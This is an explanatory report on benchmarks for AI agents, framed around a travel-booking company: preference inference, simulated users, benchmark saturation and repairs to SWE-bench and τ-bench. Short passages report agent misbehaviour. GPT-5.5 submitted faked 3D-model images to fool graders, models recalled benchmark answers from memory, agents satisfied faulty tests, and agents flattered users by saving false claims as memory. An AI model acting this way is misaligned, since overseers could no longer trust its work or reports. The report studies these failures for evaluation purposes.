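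The 12,000 examples use three kinds of history. GPT-4o picked the right tool 54% of the time when the history contained only preferred tools, 46% when it mixed tools the user had liked and disliked, and 34% when the user's tastes had changed over time. GPT-4o is an old model, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. It filled in the parameters correctly 80% of the time overall, because tools in the same group take the same inputs, so a call to the wrong tool can still have the right parameters.

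Xu, Li and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 of the examples, and it chose the right tool in 78% of the others. The histories therefore contain information that helps in choosing a tool, though the model may partly have learned how the researchers generate users. PEToolBench also tests only single tool calls, so it can't show whether a customer would get the right trip.

### Recording a history and then hiding the preference

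A test of inference needs a preference that the researchers know and the agent doesn't. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, get one by splitting the work into two phases:

1. They define ten personas with twelve preferences each, such as travelling by car.
2. A model receives one preference along with a task. Told that the user prefers driving, for example, it looks up the journey time between two universities on a map site. The researchers save its actions and screenshots as part of that persona's history.
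3. The agent under test gets the history and a new task that doesn't mention the preference, such as the time for a different journey.
4. A program checks the result against the answer for that persona.

There are 120 recordings and 480 test tasks, on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. The researchers also varied what the agent knew about the user. These are the success rates for Gemini 3 Pro:

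| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No history | 7.7% |
| The history of a user with conflicting preferences | 7.5% |
| The right user's history | 15.6% |
| A written profile with all the user's preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference the task needed | 82.9% |

The swapped history is a particularly useful check. If it had helped as much as the user's own history, the agent would have been learning about the websites rather than the user. A travel company can run the same check by giving its agent another test customer's bookings.

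People who watched the recordings identified the preference 86% of the time, so the recordings did contain the evidence. However, these people saw the relevant recording, while the agent's software had to find it first. The two recordings it retrieved included the right one for 72% of tasks. The software then always used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to infer the preference, whichever model carried out the task. The 15.6% therefore measures this pipeline better than it measures what Gemini 3 Pro could do with the whole history.

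Shin and colleagues also argue that carrying out the task is a separate bottleneck, because Gemini 3 Pro succeeded only 47% of the time even when its actions matched the right preference. That is hard to reconcile with its 83% success rate when the researchers told it the preference. Perhaps the judge accepted some inferences that were too vague to act on. Combining preferences was clearly difficult. Success fell from 23% on tasks that needed one preference to 8% on tasks that needed two, and a booking will often need more than two.

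### Three sources of history

Three other benchmarks differ mainly in where the user's history comes from. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses histories from a model that browsed live websites on behalf of invented people. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses shopping logs from a real video and shopping platform. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated iPhone filled with data about the life of one invented person, Jordan Avery.

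| | PersonaTrail | APeB | iPrefBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Browsing sessions of invented people | Up to 60 days of real shopping and viewing | 3,051 events from 26 phone apps |
| Task | 2,524 requests to apply a habit or find a page seen earlier | 5,648 cases of picking the product the user bought | 130 vague requests to carry out on the phone |
| Can the agent ask? | No | No | Yes |
| Main metric | Right site, right kind of page and right preference, all together | How often the first choice is the purchase | Share of tasks that meet every criterion |
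| Best result | 63% on one site and 26% across several, when applying a habit | 27% from the user's early, vague search and 43% from a later, precise one | 48% |

The scores aren't comparable, but each benchmark exposes a different weakness. On PersonaTrail's single-site tasks, GPT-5.4-mini without any history reached a page that met the stated request 80% of the time. None of those pages also met the user's preferences, so its overall success rate was zero. A travel company that counts only completed bookings could fail to notice when they don't match its customers' preferences.

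APeB shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on the wrong options in the test. GPT-5.2 picked the product a user had bought 96% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 26% of the time when they were products the same user had looked at before buying. With about 14 options, guessing would be right 7% of the time. A test of the travel agent should therefore include several flights that the customer might plausibly have chosen.

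The real histories also helped GPT-5.2 less than one might expect, raising its score on vague searches from 23.8% to 25.6%. The score of UniSAR, a conventional recommendation model trained on this kind of data, rose from 14.1% to 25.9%, so the histories do contain some useful information. But a purchase also depends on what was in stock and how the platform ranked the products, and nobody knows how high a perfect agent could score.

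iPrefBench is the closest of the three to the travel agent's job, because it includes a flight-booking app and a simulated user who answers questions. Its main weakness is that every task belongs to Jordan Avery, so it can't show that an agent treats two people differently. The developer can cover this with pairs of tasks in which two customers with different histories make the same request, and count a pair as passed only if both bookings are right. With 130 tasks, the best score is also uncertain by about 9 points either way.

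### Scoring the questions as well as the booking

Ning and colleagues score each task twice. A rubric covers the result, with separate criteria for the actions and for the user's preferences. They label each preference as either inferable from the history or available only by asking. The other score covers the agent's questions:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

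precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all requests for information

A repeated question counts again in the second denominator. The researchers add up the counts across all tasks before dividing.

Suppose a regular customer writes, "Book me a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on 12 May." Her history shows that she always flies direct and never before nine, but not when she wants to come back. She has chosen window and aisle seats equally often, depending on who is travelling with her, and this time she wants a window. The rubric has two actions (booking the outbound flight and booking the return) and four preferences.

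One agent asks for the return date but guesses that the user wants an aisle seat. Another asks about the date, the seat, the departure time and whether she minds a stop. A third asks only about the date and the seat.

| | Actions | Preferences | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the seat | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | Fails | 50% | 100% |
| Asks about everything | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Passes | 100% | 50% |
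| Asks only what the history doesn't reveal | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | Passes | 100% | 100% |

If the guessing agent had guessed correctly, it would have passed the task, but its recall would still be 50%. The agent that asks about everything gets the booking right, and only its precision shows that the customer had to repeat information the company already had.

The agents that Ning and colleagues tested mostly guessed instead of asking. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, met 92% of the action criteria but fully succeeded on only 48% of tasks, and its recall was 44%. When a request for a round trip gave no dates, one agent accepted the dates the app had filled in. Giving an agent more history can make this worse. With more of Jordan's history, agents asked fewer questions, and the recall of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 34% to 21%. A developer who adds memory to an agent should therefore retest whether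 it still asks questions.

Telling the agent to ask before it starts improves its results but leads to more needless questions. When the researchers added a step for this, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85% and its success rate from 39% to 54%. Its precision fell from 60% to 43%, and it asked the user questions 1.4 times per task instead of 0.2. This is probably a good trade for a travel company, because a needless question takes only a few seconds to answer, while a wrong date can cost the customer a ticket. The company should exclude any approvals required by its payment policy from the precision score, so that the agent isn't penalized for following the rules.

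### Preferences that change or don't apply

People change their habits, and ten iPrefBench tasks involve a recent shift, such as a traveller who has moved from window seats to aisle seats. In another eleven, the request contradicts the habit. Agents applied preferences less accurately on both kinds of task than on the benchmark as a whole, with no similar drop in how well they carried out the actions. With so few tasks, this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with GPT-4o's poor result on PEToolBench's changing histories. PersonaTrail can't test how agents handle changing preferences, because each of its preferences stays fixed.

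The travel agent's developer could write a booking history with two years of window seats followed by six months of aisle seats. A second version should end with only one aisle seat, on a nearly full flight. Without that version, an agent that copied the latest booking would pass.

An agent can also rely too much on a user's history. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this over-personalisation in conversational agents with memory. For example, a travel-booking agent would over-personalise if it applied a customer's own seat preference to a flight the customer was booking for a colleague.

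Flattery is a related risk. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers memory-induced sycophancy, in which an agent leans too heavily on what it remembers about the user. Its five tasks test whether the agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory when it should. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) extends the test to what a personal agent saves in its memory, profile or learned skills. If a customer wrongly insists that she doesn't need a visa, and the agent agrees and saves this as a fact, it may also skip the visa check on her next trip. A grader should therefore inspect the saved profile as well as the reply.

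### Whether simulated users behave like people

When a benchmark lets the agent ask questions, a language model usually plays the user who answers them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people by having both play the same customers, with the same agent, in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

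When playing the user, most general-purpose models were politer than people, gave more information at the start and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, prompting one model to act more like the people in the study lowered its score.

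An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that simulated the customer on τ-bench's retail tasks, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers on 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs, and 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five. Part of the increase from 0% to 31% may be chance, since some tasks that fail five times would pass on a sixth try.

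The averages also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the simulated users also matched less closely. A travel company that tests only with simulated customers could fail to notice that its agent serves one group badly.

These problems are especially serious when a benchmark tests whether an agent asks users for the information it needs. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent requests it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. Ning and colleagues told their simulated user to answer only what the agent asked, then checked 89 replies by hand and found that 86 did so accurately. This makes the test fair, but the simulated user is still unrealistic, because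 a real customer may ignore half of a question or change her mind after seeing the price.

*MirrorBench* (2026), however, cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though the study covered only maths tutoring and document writing. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing between two versions of an agent, even when they overstate how often both succeed. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For the travel agent, a few dozen customers with test accounts would be a reasonable start.

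### Privacy and real histories

Real histories would solve some of these problems, but they are hard to use safely. Yang, Chen and colleagues removed names and account numbers from the APeB logs, replaced exact times with broad periods, and reworded text that could reveal its source. They still list the risk that rare behaviour could re-identify someone, and they planned to release the data only after a privacy review. Travel records are probably harder to disguise, since a home airport and a few dates can be enough to identify someone.

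Yang, Ki and colleagues chose invented users for PersonaTrail partly to avoid this risk. But invented histories tend to be tidy. PersonaTrail's model repeated each preference over five to eight sessions, and iPrefBench's reviewers edited Jordan's data wherever the evidence for a habit was weak. Real customers book for their families, take whatever seat is left and share accounts. An agent that infers preferences well from tidy histories may be too confident with real ones.

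A travel company can run most of its tests on invented customer histories, made deliberately messy with details such as bookings for other people. It can then check whether the results hold on the real records of customers who consent, keeping those records on its own systems and away from any outside model that might store them.

The agent's handling of personal data also needs testing. Xu, Chen and colleagues list two complementary measures. The privacy leakage rate is the share of conversations in which the agent reveals something it shouldn't, such as telling one customer about another's trip. The over-secrecy rate measures how often the agent fails because it is too cautious, such as when it refuses to give a hotel the guest's name.

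## Recognising when a benchmark no longer separates agents

The best agent still fails about half the tasks on iPrefBench, the phone benchmark with a simulated user, so a travel company can expect it to remain useful for comparing agents for a while. On many older benchmarks, the leading agents' scores are so close that a higher score is weak evidence of a better agent. Even if the leaderboard shows a clear first place, a developer who uses such a benchmark to choose between models is choosing almost at random.

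### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest anyone can expect. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are low. For example, a benchmark on which the five best agents all score about 30% has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score higher.

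Their saturation index uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of tasks, n:

standard error of the gap = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which reflects how large a gap chance could produce. An index near 0 means the gap is clear, and an index near 1 means chance could easily explain it. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. Suppose a benchmark has 400 booking tasks, the best agent scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 76%. The gap is 4 points and its standard error is 13 points, so R is 0.31 and the index is 0.91, which is very high.

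Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error by dividing by √n instead of the usual n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. With n, the standard error in the example is 2.9 points and the index is 0.15, which counts as low. When they switched to n on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore much better for finding the most saturated benchmarks in a list than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

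The index also leaves out half of the definition. Its formula contains no ceiling, so five agents that all score 10% get an index of 1, the same as five that all score 99%. A developer has to look at the scores to tell the two cases apart.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size and answer format. Twenty-nine of the 60 had a high or very high index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but the 43% means that choosing a recent benchmark gives little protection against saturation.

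In a joint analysis of these properties, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Size has an effect partly because the formula includes n, so the same gap gives a lower index on a larger benchmark. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones made no clear difference.

Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long use. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as a main finding but warn that the groups they compared differ in age. Still, a travel company that needs hard tasks would probably do well to ask its most experienced booking staff for them.

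### What hiding the tasks can and cannot do

Developers often hear that they should keep their test tasks private. Akhtar and colleagues studied too few private benchmarks to rule out that this helps prevent saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent it, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a random draw of four from the 60 would have contained no saturated benchmarks about 6% of the time, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit.

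The conclusion is probably right anyway, for a simpler reason. Secrecy guards against contamination by keeping tasks and answers out of a model's training data, but it doesn't stop agents from getting better at the work. Suppose a company writes 100 private tasks about rebooking cancelled flights. A year later, new models rebook flights reliably and pass 98 of the tasks, even though none had leaked.

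METR has run short of tasks that are hard enough for the best models, even though it keeps some of its tasks private and tests open-source models on them only through providers that retain no data.

Private tasks can also become less useful as a team reuses them. A team that adjusts its prompts every week to pass more of the same 100 tasks will gradually fit the agent to those tasks, even though the model never saw them in training. Keeping tasks private makes a high score more believable, but the team still needs harder tasks once its agent can do the old ones.

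### When pass or fail hides the difference

When a benchmark saturates, developers usually look for harder tasks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that scoring causes much of the problem. Most agent benchmarks record each trial only as a pass or fail, which they say discards the information that would separate the best agents.

Researchers re-scored published results from eight benchmarks and sorted the agents on each into tiers. The highest-scoring agent heads the first tier, and lower-scoring agents join it in order until one trails the leader by more than chance can explain. That agent heads the second tier, and the process repeats. If the top ten agents form a single tier, their scores on the benchmark do not separate the other nine from the leader.

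The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified now span 3.6 points and form one tier, down from 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024. They still have room to improve, since each solves 76% to 80% of the tasks and together they solve 91%, but they mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the leading agents all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 that could separate them.

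Errors in the tests are also larger than the gaps between agents. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. That figure varies between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. When Dong and colleagues corrected the results of the top 30 agents, the top tier shrank from 23 agents to five. A better grader therefore helps identify the leading group, but it doesn't settle the order within a group. The correction reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

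A pass mark also hides differences among the results above it. In ALE-Bench, agents enter 40 optimisation contests, and the official score, their average contest performance, splits the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human. Partial credit for runs below the pass mark didn't help separate the models, because the useful differences were above it.

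Raising the pass mark did not solve this either. When a pass required matching the contest's winner, the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. Each pass mark separates agents within one band of ability. A new version of a benchmark would also have new tasks, which this comparison doesn't cover.

### A score with room above the expert

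Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks that produce a number, such as a running time or a price. J is the agent's result, J_base is a simple baseline and J_ref is the result of a strong reference solution, such as an expert's:

score = gate × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

The gate is 1 if the work is valid and 0 if it isn't. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and better work scores higher, up to 3.

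Suppose the travel agent has to plan the cheapest five-city trip that meets the traveller's constraints. A simple search finds a $1,200 itinerary, and an experienced human booker finds one for $900.

| Agent's itinerary | Pass or fail against the booker | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 0.63 |
| $900 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $800 | 1 | 1.41 |
| $800, but it breaks a constraint | 0 | 0 |

The score in the third row is log(800 / 1,200) / log(900 / 1,200), or 1.41. Because of the logarithm, each further saving of the same percentage adds the same amount to the score. The limit of 3 stops a single odd task from dominating the average. Without it, an agent that saved 10% would score more than 10 on a task where the booker's itinerary was only 1% cheaper than the baseline. Such tasks are better left out, since their reference is too weak to set a useful scale.

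Five of the eight benchmarks had published results detailed enough for Dong and colleagues to try graded scoring. AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency measure how much an agent speeds up code, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with the graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 3 |
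| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 4% | 3 | Not available |

The graded score separated more agents than pass-or-fail scoring did on two benchmarks and fewer on one. It helped most on ALE-Bench, where pass-or-fail scoring no longer separated any agents. A developer whose benchmark still separates agents has little reason to change the scoring.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores trials as pass or fail, but some of its tests measure a number to decide the result. In one task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query, checks whether it beat a threshold and discards the time. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks work like this. They reran 13 of them with four models and three trials each, and kept the measurements.

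Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied when their runs were scored as pass or fail. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, every run by these three models passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Opus and 1.3 times for the other two. Differences that large matter to someone who needs fast code, but across all 13 tasks, numerical scores separated only one of the tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, and the evidence for that was borderline.

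This method wouldn't help with most of a travel agent's work. The researchers found no similar tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. Most tasks on these benchmarks have a correct end state. For example, a reservation can't be improved once it is for the right person on the right flight. The method also doesn't suit work that people grade against a rubric, such as GDPval's reports and slide decks, because no single number measures its quality.

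Agents can also raise a numerical score without doing the task well. A travel-booking agent that scores higher for cheaper trips may choose a 14-hour layover unless the traveller's constraints rule it out, so the benchmark must score only trips that meet every constraint.

Cost can still distinguish agents that tie on success. Among the agents in Terminal-Bench's top ten that log their tokens, the highest median token use per run is 7.3 times the lowest. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a score that combined cost and quality mostly ranked models by cost.

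### How fast headroom disappears

A developer also needs to estimate how long a hard benchmark will stay hard. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the index, traces the best score from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and then 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

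Better models account for only part of this rise. The July harness added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The testers also allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Claude Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

The index still has room to separate agents, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it may not for long. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds of success rose about 27-fold. Another 13 months at that rate would take the best agent to about 95%. This extrapolation is crude because the set-ups changed, but a developer who adopts the index now should probably plan for about a year of use.

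A lenient grader can make agents appear to reach a benchmark's ceiling even sooner. CAIS, which developed the index with Scale AI, tested whether AI judges could replace the human ones. 新智元 reports that judges calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

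METR's measurements of agents on software tasks become less certain near the top of the test's range. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent solves nearly all the tasks, METR has little data on where the curve crosses, so the estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks. METR reports that after an expansion in January 2026, the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more.

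In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls METR's task suite nearly saturated. Cotra gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks are also the ones whose human completion times are most often guesses. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Five months earlier, the longest horizon it had measured was about five hours.

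METR has since added harder tasks, and the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer and that some are open-ended. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks that depend on judgement may therefore keep separating agents for longer than tasks a program can check, but people have to grade them, which costs more.

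A benchmark suite can remain useful for one purpose after it fails at another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human task times. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data is therefore much better evidence of the long-run trend than of which of two new models is ahead.

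Agents also saturate benchmarks for different kinds of work at different times. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. After coding benchmarks have saturated, a browser benchmark may still be hard for an AI agent that books travel by clicking through web pages.

### Signs to check

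The most direct check is to compare two agents task by task. Suppose the developer runs the current travel agent and a new version on 100 tasks. Both pass the same 85 tasks and fail the same nine, so they differ only on the other six. If the new version passes five of those and the current agent passes one, the new version leads by 4 points, but two equally good agents would split six such tasks at least that unevenly 22% of the time. When several comparisons in a row end with gaps smaller than the sampling error, the benchmark no longer helps the developer choose between agents.

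The developer should also read every task that the best agent still fails. If the agent passes 90 of 100 tasks and eight of the ten it fails are broken, the highest fair score is 92, so the agent has only two tasks left to gain. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. When tests are faulty in this way, a higher score may mean only that an agent has learned to satisfy them.

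Answers that a model recalls from training are harder to spot, because the trajectory can look like good work. The developer can change the fares on a copy of a booking site so that a different flight is the cheapest, then run the task again. An agent that still picks the old flight without comparing prices is probably relying on memory. The developer can also ask the model for the answer without giving it any tools. If it names the right flight on an invented airline, it has almost certainly seen the task before. To check a whole benchmark, the developer can compare scores on the original tasks with scores on altered versions of equal difficulty, and treat a drop larger than the sampling error as a warning.

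The last sign is that the product improves while the benchmark score doesn't. Suppose the company's staff used to take over from the agent on 12% of bookings and now do so on 6%, while the score has stayed at 95%. The agent has improved at something the benchmark doesn't test, as Qodo found with its one-shot coding problems. High scores alongside work that people won't accept also suggest that the benchmark misses something. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

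The right response depends on which sign appears. If agents remember the answers, the developer should drop the affected tasks entirely, because passing them is no longer evidence of ability. If the tasks are sound but the best agents all pass them, the developer should stop using the benchmark to choose between models. The developer can still run it before each release, because if a new version fails ten of those tasks, something has probably broken.

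## How benchmarks are repaired, extended and replaced

When a benchmark is no longer useful, its developers may fix the faulty tasks, add harder ones, introduce new ones every few months, or replace the benchmark with a new one under nearly the same name. A travel company that has used the benchmark for a year then has to work out how useful its old scores still are, which depends on what changed.

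| Revision | What changes | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Faulty instructions, environments or graders | A corrected grader can re-mark saved trials, but other fixes need new trials |
| Extension | The benchmark gains harder tasks or new abilities | Scores on the old tasks still hold, but the new total measures something else |
| Refresh | New tasks of the same kind arrive on a schedule | Each score holds only for its own set of tasks |
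| Replacement | A different benchmark takes over | Old scores remain as a record, and nothing converts them |

Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to show whether older results can be reused. A change in the first part means that users must rerun their trials, because the tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits are different. A change in the second means that they only need to regrade, and a change in the third means that they can reuse old results as they are. Version 2.1, released before this rule, reworded instructions and raised resource limits, so users must rerun older trials even though only the second number changed. Other benchmarks number their versions differently, so a developer still has to read the list of changes.

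### Two successors to SWE-bench

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks. Each task pairs a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that fixed it. The agent sees the report and the code from before the fix. Its repair passes if it satisfies hidden tests for the fix and breaks nothing that worked before.

The first revision of SWE-bench filtered out flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the original tests rejected correct repairs, many issue reports were too vague, and some tests failed because of the computer's set-up. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Because filtering only removes tasks, anyone who had kept task-by-task results could calculate an agent's score on the 500 without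 running it again, provided the environment had not changed.

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by faulty tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one task was to make a tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that weren't in the report. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests covered three.

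The 59.4% is a share of the hardest tasks and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The leading model had already reached 81%.

Some models passed tasks that looked impossible, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report did not clearly require, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report. This is strong evidence of contamination on particular tasks, but weaker evidence about the overall effect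 on scores, because OpenAI published examples and no estimate of how many points memory adds. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro.

Pro has longer and more realistic coding tasks, 731 of them public. Within eight months, the pass rate of the best models on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It worked like this:

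1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. Agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. By this method 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. By their judgement 249 were broken, or 34.1%.

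The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither figure includes faults the filter missed. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It retracted its advice to use Pro about five months after giving it and did not name a successor.

OpenAI's earlier check found contamination to be rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified. But both benchmarks take their tasks from the records of software projects, and OpenAI thinks this explains the faults they share. The people who wrote the projects' tests were checking one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than defining what any acceptable solution must do.

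### A score of 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

An agent can honestly score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can still pass many of the broken ones.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the higher count, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks, or 42%.

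Some of these passes come from tests that accept incomplete repairs because they check too little. The investigating agents judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Both numbers are too small to account for all the passes on broken tasks, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test or an incomplete or misleading prompt. It may have guessed the missing detail from the surrounding code, remembered it, or found it in the project's history, a route CAIS had to block when it ran Pro.

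Adjusting a benchmark score for the overall share of broken tasks does not correct it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, for example, dividing a score of 80.3% by 0.7 gives 115%, which is impossible. The only remedy is to check each task and decide whether the pass or failure was deserved.

### Corrected versions of τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld

Researchers have done that work for several of the benchmarks on the travel agent's shortlists. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. They estimate that errors had capped scores at about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. One answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Another accepted three changes to a reservation in only one order, although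 other orders were also valid. The simulated customer's instructions also lacked a detail, such as which of two credit cards to pay with, in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks.

The researchers corrected the answer keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
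|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place on the original version to first on the corrected one. With only 50 tasks, chance could easily explain the original gaps between the three models, as well as GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 after the corrections. But GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen gained 9, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The faults had understated GPT-5's ability much more than Qwen's, so the original scores gave an airline almost no basis for choosing between the two.

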